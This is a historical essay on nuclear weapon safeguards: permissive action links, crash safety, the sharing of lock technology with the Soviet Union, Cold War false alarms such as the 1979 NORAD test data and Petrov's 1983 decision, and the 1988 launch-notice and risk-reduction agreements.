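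The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner answered in his memorandum that headquarters could hold the combinations at any level of command and, if necessary, release them to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier level of readiness. This made the locks easier for the military to accept, but it meant that a lock restricted only people without the code. The engineers also changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping that officers would find it less objectionable.

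The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme precedence in March 1963, but it still ran far behind Wiesner's dates. In 1974, during fighting between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe had no PALs, and the armed forces took two more years to finish fitting them. As late as 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. The order also left out the long-range missiles in the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those until a feasibility report was ready, and the Air Force did not finish adding comparable controls to its missiles and bombers until about 1976.

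### How a coded lock works

A nuclear weapon explodes only if electricity reaches the detonators in its conventional explosives. Before that can happen, its arming circuits have to charge a firing unit, much as a camera charges its flash. A permissive action link leaves a gap in the arming circuits. In a prototype that Los Alamos described in January 1961, a cable connected a socket on the outside of the weapon to a small decoder deep inside. The decoder closed the gap, allowing the weapon to be armed, only if someone entered the right code at the socket.

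The code that unlocks the weapon is separate from the order to fire. The crew uses other codes to check that an order from the president is authentic. A crew that receives a forged order, or decides to act without one, still cannot arm a locked weapon, so preventing unauthorized use does not depend only on the crew's obedience.

A code of *n* decimal digits has 10ⁿ possible settings, so someone who tries *k* different codes at random has a *k*/10ⁿ chance of finding the right one. The early electromechanical locks used four digits. A thief who could test a code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later models took six digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. If such a lock allowed ten attempts, the thief's chance would be one in 100,000. The most advanced type in use in the 1980s took twelve digits.

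Designers recognized from the start that a skilled thief would open the casing and wire around the switch instead of guessing the code. They put the decoder where he would have to take the weapon apart to reach it, and disguised its markings so that he could not tell what it did without the manual. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later weapons had a protective skin, and piercing it ruined the mechanism.

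The two-person rule applies to people with authorized access. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to arm one alone. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes how locks can enforce this by requiring two different codes at nearly the same moment, so that each person needs to know only one. The rule protects against one disturbed or corrupt officer, but much less against two working together, and not at all against a commander who can order both to comply.

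### Surviving a crash

Locks are not enough to prevent a detonation in an accident, because fire and impact can make unintended electrical connections. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two hydrogen bombs failed.

Designers later surrounded the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches, or strong links. One closes on a specific signal from the operator, the other only after the weapon has sensed the right kind of flight. If each has a chance of one in a thousand of failing in an accident, the chance that both fail is

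10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, and a fire that damaged both switches in the same way would make the true figure worse. Designers therefore added weak links, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire the weak link should fail first and leave the weapon dead before the strong links give way.

The flight sensors also offer some protection against theft. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* gives the example of a bomb that arms only after it detects the air pressure changes of a real drop. It would not go off in a storage bunker even if someone defeated its lock.

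The explosives can also detonate without any signal, as they did in the Thule crash of 1968. Designers arrange them so that an explosion starting at a single point compresses the nuclear material too unevenly for a chain reaction. The American standard allows at most one chance in a million that such an accident will produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The blast can still scatter plutonium, and designers have tried to reduce that danger by using explosives that are harder to set off by fire or impact.

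### Letting Moscow know

American officials disclosed the existence of the locks. In December 1962, the month the United States presented its working paper on accidental war in Geneva, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described American precautions against accidental and unauthorized use and said he hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. American scientists passed the idea to Soviet colleagues more quietly, through unofficial contacts such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control.

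The United States wanted safer Soviet weapons for its own protection, since a missile fired by a rebellious Soviet officer could kill Americans. Telling Moscow about the locks on American weapons could also reassure Soviet leaders, who particularly feared West German access to nuclear arms. A bomb that a West German pilot could not arm without an American code was less alarming to them than one protected only by a young sentry with a carbine.

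The Americans shared the principle of the locks but not the engineering details. A Soviet designer could learn that a coded switch in the arming circuit was feasible and that the Americans thought it worth the money, but not where the switch sat, how the circuit worked or how the weapon resisted tampering. Some accounts date the first American approach to Moscow about the locks to 1971 and add that the Soviets were not interested. Those accounts are consistent with the story of 1962 if the later approach offered design details, which would have gone well beyond the earlier public speech.

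### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why a government shares nuclear safety technology with some countries but not others. He compares American decisions about the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan in the 2000s, using documents and interviews to trace how officials and scientists reasoned.

The obvious political explanation is that a government shares safeguards when it fears an accident more than it fears strengthening the recipient. Ding argues that the technology matters too. A simple idea, such as putting a coded switch in the arming circuit, can be conveyed in a speech. More complex safety systems depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, experts have to discuss sensitive matters at length, with enough trust to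 do so without revealing more than they intend.

On this account, the Kennedy administration could inform Moscow even though the two countries' weapons designers had hardly any relationship. The more demanding cooperation with Russia in the 1990s came after American and Soviet laboratory scientists had begun working together, notably in a joint experiment in 1988 to measure nuclear tests. Contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories were newer and less extensive. Washington did not supply the locks to China, and American allegations of Chinese espionage ended most of the laboratory exchanges in 1999. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to civil nuclear safety and security that was eager to learn, so a lack of interest was not the obstacle. Pakistan received American equipment and training for guarding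 its weapons after 2001, but not the locks themselves.

Ding's argument is persuasive about what complex transfers require, but with only four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust among scientists from that of relations among governments. Russia in the 1990s was a poor former enemy that wanted American help, while China was a rising power suspected of spying. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries in its position to build nuclear weapons, and some Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden way to disable their bombs. A purely political theory would also have predicted success with Russia and failure with China and Pakistan.

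A better test would be a pair of countries whose experts trust each other while their governments do not. China and the United States have recently come close to this. According to NTI (2026), rivalry has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, but specialists from both countries met again near Beijing in July 2026 as part of a dialogue begun in 2018. Those meetings have not revived the official programme. This is consistent with Ding's view that trust among experts makes a complex transfer possible but cannot make a government want one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the locks and applies it to sharing AI safety methods, arguing that experts should start talking well before their governments need them to.

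### Does a safer rival become a stronger one?

One objection to sharing lock technology is that locks make weapons easier to deploy, as the American experience suggests. Kennedy held back weapons from Europe until he had a plan to lock them, and American commanders came to accept the locks partly because they could then scatter weapons in a crisis to protect them from surprise attack without losing control of them. With good locks, Soviet leaders might likewise have felt able to put more warheads on missiles and bombers. In the 1950s they had kept warheads in storage, and a warhead in a guarded depot is safer than a locked one on an aircraft waiting to take off.

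The reply is that Moscow had other reasons to raise its readiness, above all the fear of losing its missiles before it could fire them. If Moscow was going to put warheads on alert anyway, the United States was better off if those warheads had locks. This argument fits the Soviet Union, which built a large force at high readiness without any known American locks. It is weaker for a country that keeps its warheads in storage mainly because it does not trust its field commanders, since locks could remove that reason for keeping them there.

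The other worry is that sharing a lock exposes its owner's designs. A permissive action link is only partly like the hotline's cipher machine, which revealed no secrets. The link's code can stay secret when the principle is public, but its protection against rewiring depends on where the parts are and what happens when someone disturbs them. A full set of drawings might help a thief who had stolen an American bomb, and might reveal something about the warhead around the lock. That is a good reason to withhold drawings, but not to hide the existence of locks, and the limit the Americans set on disclosure in 1962 was about right.

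### What is known about Soviet practice

There is little sign that the American hints worked quickly. Podvig (2025) writes that early Soviet procedures required a clear order from the high command, including codes that units checked against ones the General Staff had distributed in advance. Blocking devices similar to permissive action links came much later. Officers could use such authorization codes to confirm that an order was genuine, but the codes could not physically stop an officer from acting without one. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, described the Soviet method as people watching people who watched still other people.

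By the end of the Cold War, the Soviet system also had technical barriers. Gennady Pavlov, a retired Soviet missile officer, told a US Senate subcommittee that each step in releasing weapons had a time limit, and that the blocking system switched itself back on if the time ran out. The Russian account in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* claims that the command system "precludes" accidental or unauthorized launch commands, which no test could establish. Much of the Western knowledge comes from people who worked inside the system. Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, for example, drew on discussions with Russian experts, including former launch officers. Such witnesses can describe procedures well, but they would not necessarily know how the locks performed across the whole force.

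The attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 showed that locks on weapons do not remove the danger of officials with control over those weapons turning against the government. Three men had briefcases with authorizing codes: Gorbachev, the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Yazov and Moiseyev had supported the coup and that its leaders had probably obtained Gorbachev's codes. Moiseyev said afterwards that he had changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless. If he did, he prevented misuse but also showed that a general could shut the president out. The Moscow Times concluded that the authorizing codes were neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the military held the separate controls that enabled the weapons.

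The safeguards also cost money to maintain. A paper published by the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States reported that poor maintenance in the 1990s had weakened or disabled some of Russia's technical protections. It cited a CIA warning that the General Staff's unlock codes might be fairly widely distributed among alternative command centres, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own. Article 1 still bound Russia at the time, but it left each government to judge what was necessary, so even proof of the decay would not have clearly established a violation.

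The public record does not show whether either government improved any safeguard because of the 1971 agreement. The American locks predate it, and the Soviet devices could have come from American hints, espionage or the Soviet leadership's own distrust of its officers. Basic facts about the American safeguards are also disputed. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force set the unlock code on those missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the lock useless against anyone who knew the code. The Air Force has denied his claim.

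## False alarms and weapon accidents after 1971

The accidents agreement established roughly when each government had to write to the other, but not what to write. Drafting, approving and translating a message could take up much of a missile's flight time. American and Soviet commissioners addressed this problem in a protocol they signed in Geneva on 30 September 1976, exactly five years after the agreement. It took effect in March 1977. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have stayed entirely secret until Jimmy Carter's presidential library released it in 2013.

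The U.S. Department of Defense attached the protocol to its 1977 paper on the hotline. In an emergency, the first message would normally be just a code word and a number.

| Code | Situation | What the sender asks or promises |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Details will follow |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information |
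| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent an unarmed missile abroad in a direction that the other side could misread | Details will follow |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the other side's actions | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information |
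| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow |

Both governments kept the full text for each code on file. The text for code 222 ran to about 75 words, which took the hotline's teleprinters more than a minute to print. The code took a few seconds and needed no translation. The agreement had let a government ignore a request for information, but the protocol required a government that received code 222, 333 or 555 to urgently send whatever relevant information it had.

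The codes saved time but carried very little information. A Soviet officer who read "ATOM 222" would learn that the Americans had seen something they thought dangerous, but not how many missiles they saw, where, or what American forces were doing about it.

### A missile off Oregon

One chance to use code 222 came at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and put him into a conference call. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written later that day, describes the alarm. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a ballistic missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast of Oregon. Odom listened to officers repeat that they had high confidence in the system and wondered what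 to do in the four or five minutes left.

Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called a higher-level "NUCFLASH" conference with Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the military chief, General David Jones. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

This alarm fits Article 3 of the agreement, on unidentified objects, better than the famous one a month later, because a warning radar actually reported an object. American officials could still have argued that one missile falling into the open ocean did not create a risk of war, but nobody senior enough to make that judgement was on the call. The Pentagon planned for the president to approve a short hotline message during a NUCFLASH conference. The duty officer never called one, so the question of notifying Moscow was unlikely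 to come up.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, operated the warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its computers were running software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent the picture to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

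Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of what followed. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon noticed that the display conflicted with the sensors. It showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars and the satellites that sense the heat of a launch were working and had detected none. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president, and its members agreed in less than six minutes that the warning was false. By then air defense commanders had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, had taken off without the president.

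Other accounts are more alarming. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Arms Control Association writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was reporting on a failure in his own department and had reason to make it sound well contained. But his report was top secret, and the president could easily have checked whether the bombers had gone on alert, so Brown is probably right about the alert level. The disagreement over the timing is harder to resolve. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that December that they had seen a very high probability of error almost from the outset.

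According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), popular accounts that blame the alarm on one careless person distort what happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, for example, says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Engineers never established how the simulation got into the live display, and four months later NORAD's commander told the Air Force he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had failed. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

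Washington sent Moscow no message that day. Article 3 arguably did not apply, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the officers had seen only a simulation on a screen. For the first minute or so, though, they could not tell the simulation from a real detection, and that was when a message could have been useful. The take-offs were a better reason to send one, because Soviet observers might have noticed ten fighters and the president's command post leaving the ground for no apparent reason. Code 666 existed for actions that the other side could misread, but Article 5 made such a message optional.

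### Brezhnev's complaint

Newspapers had reported the story by 11 November. Two days later Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an "oral message" from Brezhnev, the diplomatic term for a text an ambassador delivers on his leader's behalf. Vance (1979) enclosed it in his evening report to Carter. Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of a nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most troubled by press reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time, which meant the world could come to the edge of war without the president's knowledge. He wanted such errors excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

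Brezhnev did not mention the 1971 agreement. He referred only to "reports" and did not claim that Soviet forces had noticed anything on the day. It is still unclear whether Soviet intelligence had picked up the alarm before the press did. As Dobrynin left, Assistant Secretary George Vest told him that the Americans were still reviewing the incident and had ways to make sure their forces did not move by mistake.

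American officials then argued over how to reply. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, told Brzezinski that the message was the start of a propaganda campaign and deserved a sharp answer. He pointed out that TASS was already making the same argument, a month before NATO was due to decide on new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden motives. In a memorandum posted by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans wouldn't also worry if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

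Odom had a point about TASS, but the Soviet government could exploit the incident and still be frightened by it. Shulman's point about frequency is harder to check. Carter had earlier received an official count, also posted by the National Security Archive, of only seven false alarms since 1960, the latest in December 1976. In all seven cases, NORAD's commander had declared no confidence in the warning. The count may have left out alarms that officers dismissed at a lower level.

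The United States explained the alarm to its allies before it answered the Soviets. On 28 November the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told the NATO governments what had caused the alarm, that it had taken six minutes to identify, and that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons. It also urged them to present a united front before the December meeting. The Soviet embassy received its answer on 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, from an official well below Vance's rank. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. On 19 December the Soviets responded that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

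On 10 November, before the story broke, the United States could have given the Soviet Union an explanation like the one the allies got, with little political risk. The two governments could have discussed it privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, whose members had written the six codes. None of the papers on the dispute mentions using the commission.

### The chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm came seven months later, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command centers to show that the connection was working. Each message gave the number of missiles detected, normally 000. That night some of the zeros changed to twos, and officers at Strategic Air Command saw warnings of two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then 200. The nuclear weapons analyst Stephen Schwartz, in a thread reposted on Democratic Underground as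 *On June 3, 1980, warning displays at the Strategic Air Command*, puts the first warning at 2:26 a.m. and the second 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. By Schwartz's account, NORAD's duty officers took about three minutes to establish that the alarm was false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

NORAD sent up no fighters this time, and the president's command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. In the Pacific, another airborne command post took off after officers had decided that the warning was false, and it flew for several hours. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews again prepared to leave. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers could not make it fail again, and Carter marked the sentence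 with an exclamation point.

The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from June 1980. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. He had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association puts it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because the fault that night turned zeros into twos, which could easily produce the number 2,200, and because Odom told a colleague that he had monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie". But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm,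 so he seems to have merged the two.

Brown assured Carter that people reading the data would always catch such errors before anyone did something irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the officers might have reacted more strongly in a political crisis or during Soviet missile tests. The second possibility was realistic. According to a White House memorandum posted by the National Security Archive, American sensors detected two real Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands on 14 March 1980. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the president's command post began to roll before officers worked out, five minutes later, that both missiles would land in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed during those five minutes, the satellites would have confirmed that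 missiles were in the air.

The 1971 agreement imposed the same duties as it had in November, and the Americans again sent no notice. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko asked the American ambassador in Moscow about the alerts, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie. Muskie told him that the false signals had created no danger of war because any response depended on human judgement.

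His answer covered only American judgement. Reporters had asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, which could in turn alarm the Americans. An official said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A message under code 666, followed by a sentence about the engines, would have given those Soviet officers an explanation.

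### Petrov's decision, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet warning satellites. Relations were very tense, partly because the United States was about to deploy the missiles that NATO had approved in 1979 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). An alarm indicated that one missile, and then four more, had left the United States. According to Sweeney (2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*), Petrov's duty was to alert his superiors. He told them that it was a false alarm.

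According to Physics Today, Petrov later said his main reason for doubting the alarm was that an American attack would have come as a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles were far too few. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which could detect a missile only minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing. According to *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as launches. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

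The small number of missiles gave Petrov good reason to doubt a deliberate attack, but much less reason to doubt an unauthorized one. A rebellious American launch crew might well have fired about five missiles. Article 2 of the agreement would have required Washington to notify Moscow of such a launch, but Petrov could not have put much weight on not having received a message after only a few minutes. The absence of missiles on radar settled the question for him, as it had for the Americans in 1979 and 1980.

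On his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig questions the popular story that Petrov averted a full-scale nuclear war. Any launch would have had to go through other officers and the political leaders, who would also have wanted confirmation from the radars. Petrov's decision still mattered because it kept a false report from reaching frightened people with little time to think.

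This false alarm fits Article 3 more closely than any other. Satellites in a missile warning system had reported unidentified objects, and the report could clearly have created a risk of war that autumn. The Soviet Union is not known to have told Washington anything. If Petrov's superiors believed him at once, they could have concluded that there was no risk and that they did not need to send a message. An early message would have been useful, since the Americans could have replied within minutes that they had launched nothing.

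The longer silence is easier to explain. The Soviet government kept the episode secret until its own collapse, and the public learned of it only in the early 1990s. Telling Washington afterwards would have meant admitting that the new satellites could not distinguish missiles from sunlit clouds. An American planner might have found that useful, so Soviet leaders, who feared a surprise attack, had a security reason to hide it. They probably broke no promise, because the agreement required immediate warning of a danger but had no clause about disclosing a defect once the danger had passed.

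### K-219

On 3 October 1986, leaking fuel exploded in a missile tube of the Soviet submarine K-219, north-east of Bermuda. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. Three men died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after shutting down the reactors by hand.

Gorbachev informed Reagan of the submarine fire in a message that Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019) describes as brief and reassuring. The National Security Archive (2016) dates the notice to 3 October, but Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) records the telephone call that relayed it on Saturday the 4th and adds, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The fire was therefore probably about a day old when he heard of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reports that the message, which arrived two hours before TASS published the news, ruled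 out a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch and radioactive contamination. Reagan expressed regret for the deaths and offered help. None of these accounts identifies the line that carried the message, so it could have been the hotline or the embassy.

K-219 sank on Monday 6 October at 11:03 a.m. Moscow time, which matches the 4 a.m. Washington time given in the White House's *News Summary* (1986). The Soviet leadership met the same day, and Politburo (1986), the record of that meeting, shows why it kept the Americans informed. Gorbachev told his colleagues that informing the Americans quickly had been worthwhile, because Reagan had thanked them. He proposed sending news of the sinking to Washington, the International Atomic Energy Agency and TASS. Several members worried that the Americans would try to raise the wreck, and Gorbachev wanted the announcement to mention Soviet plans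 for the wreck to discourage such an attempt.

The leaders also discussed how much to admit. Admiral Vladimir Chernavin reported that the warheads could not cause a nuclear explosion, but that up to 40 kilograms of conventional explosive could detonate under certain conditions and scatter plutonium. He expected corrosion to spread some radioactivity near the sea floor over a long period. Gorbachev first suggested mentioning possible contamination at great depth, then suggested saying more vaguely that experts were studying the consequences. By the end of the meeting he wanted to state that there was no threat of contamination. American officials, who had aircraft over the site and found no radiation, agreed that the wreck posed no immediate danger. Gorbachev's final wording was broadly accurate but left out the risks Chernavin had described.

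On the first day, an explosion beside nuclear warheads, within missile range of the American coast, arguably met both of Article 2's conditions, a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of war. But the Politburo record does not mention the 1971 agreement. Gorbachev was thinking of the damage secrecy had done after the Chernobyl reactor accident in April and of his meeting with Reagan in Iceland, due to begin on 11 October. The Americans could also see the burning submarine, so he had little to gain by keeping quiet.

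The practice continued after that summit. When another Soviet nuclear submarine caught fire and sank off Norway in April 1989, Gorbachev sent short messages to President George H. W. Bush and the prime ministers of Britain and Norway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews of the Russian warning radars. They saw a multistage rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. To them, it could have been a single missile meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion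 before a larger attack.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned, about 24 minutes after launch. It is uncertain how close Yeltsin came to a decision. Russia had no quarrel with the West at the time that could have made an attack seem likely, and he may have enjoyed showing that he was in command.

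Norway was not a party to the 1971 agreement, but it had given notice of the launch. Russia had inherited the Soviet side of the agreement, which Russia Matters still listed as in force in January 2020. Under Article 3, Moscow should have notified Washington if it thought that the object on its radars could lead to war. Washington could have answered a hotline question quickly and credibly, because American scientists had helped to launch the rocket. No such message is publicly known. Yeltsin spoke openly about the alarm within a day, so secrecy is an unlikely reason. Radar tracking probably showed that the rocket was no threat before anyone thought of sending a message.

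### Has anyone ever sent a formal notice?

No document in the declassified record of these cases shows either government sending one of the six codes or any other message that invokes the 1971 agreement. This does not prove that neither ever did, because the public record of the hotline is incomplete. The protocol itself stayed secret for 37 years, and a message sent under it could also have stayed secret. The most promising candidate is the reported Soviet message of 1984 about a stray missile over the Barents Sea. Code 444 covers almost exactly that kind of accident, but nobody has published the message's text.

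The lack of notices does not by itself show bad faith. In the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, American sensors had detected no objects, so the United States could reasonably hold that it owed Moscow no notice, and the press exposed the faults within days. The Soviet government concealed a fault for years after 1983. In every false alarm, officers also checked one set of sensors against another and resolved their doubts faster than their government was likely to draft or approve a message.

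| Case | Duty under the 1971 agreement | What the governments sent | What ended the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| American radar alarm, 3 October 1979 | Article 3, if one missile falling at sea could create a risk of war | Nothing known | No second radar confirmed the track, and the time of impact passed |
| American test data, 9 November 1979 | Doubtful, since sensors detected nothing; a message about the take-offs was optional | No American notice; Brezhnev complained through his ambassador four days later | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
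| American chip failure, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Doubtful, for the same reason | No American notice; Soviet diplomats asked about it | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 26 September 1983 | Article 3, unless Soviet officers saw no risk of war | Nothing known; secret until the early 1990s | Petrov's judgement, then clear ground radars |
| K-219, 3–6 October 1986 | Article 2, if a detonation seemed possible and could create a risk of war | A message from Gorbachev to Reagan, by an unnamed channel, then news of the sinking | The crew shut down the reactors; the submarine sank without a nuclear explosion |
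| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Article 3 for Russia, if it saw a risk of war; none for Norway | Norway's advance notice, which did not reach the radar crews; no known Russian message | Radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia |

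## Launch notices and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Article 4 of the accidents agreement required each government to announce planned missile launches in advance if they would "extend beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". Both countries regularly tested long-range missiles, and in its first minutes a test detected by satellite or radar can look like an attack. The article did not specify how far in advance a government had to announce a launch or what the announcement had to contain.

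### The launches that Article 4 missed

Article 4 did not apply to the many Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles that ended on the Kamchatka peninsula, inside the Soviet Union. American missiles launched from California towards the Marshall Islands left American territory, but not in the direction of the Soviet Union. The wording fitted submarine launches badly. Moscow could fairly have argued that it owed no notice of the two missiles that alarmed Strategic Air Command in March 1980, because both landed in the Soviet Union.

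Two other agreements covered some of the remaining launches, according to the official background text in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required each side to warn ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but neither side had to say that the danger was a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of some intercontinental missile launches, but the United States never ratified it.

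| Planned launch | Article 4 (1971) | Incidents at sea (1972) | SALT II (never ratified) | Launch agreement (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intercontinental missile, landing at home | No | No | No | Yes |
| Several intercontinental missiles, landing at home | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One intercontinental missile, landing in the ocean | Only if towards the other country | Warning of a danger area | Yes | Yes |
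| Submarine missile, landing in the ocean | Only if towards the other country | Warning of a danger area | No | Yes |
| Shorter-range missile, landing abroad | Only if towards the other country | Only if it endangers traffic at sea | No | No |

In 1982 Reagan proposed that the two countries notify each other of all long-range ballistic missile launches, and negotiators wrote this into their draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In May 1988, with START still three years from signature, the United States suggested making the notices a separate agreement. The Soviet Union accepted, and the two foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 31 May.

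### What a launch notice contains

Under the 1988 agreement, each government must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it is going. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads or dummy warheads will land. It is valid for four days starting on the planned date, so a notice for 10 May covers a launch up to and including 13 May. The sender does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within those four days.

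The negotiators also protected military secrets. For a submarine launch, a government has to name only a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The sender gives map coordinates for the landing area but decides how large to make it. The notice does not have to include the missile's type or the hour of launch. START later required details of the radio signals a missile transmits during a test, but these helped the other side check compliance and did little to prevent a false alarm.

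A launch notice lets a warning officer compare sensor data with what the other government announced. A single missile that rises from the announced site and heads for the announced area is probably the test. The officer cannot be certain, because a government planning an attack could announce a test as cover, but one announced missile would do little to hide a mass attack. Regular notices also make an unannounced launch more suspicious, so a government that forgets to send one may cause more alarm than if the two sides had never exchanged notices.

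### Why the governments wanted a second link

Launch notices needed a channel that staff could use without involving the president. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting a much more ambitious plan. In the early 1980s, their working group proposed centers in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the staffs would also have kept in touch during a nuclear terrorism incident and discussed each other's forces and doctrines.

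Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987 that gave the centers a narrower job. According to the official account in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centers have no crisis management role, and the hotline is reserved for heads of government. The centers mainly exchange the notices that other agreements require, starting with launch notices under Article 4 and under the incidents at sea agreement.

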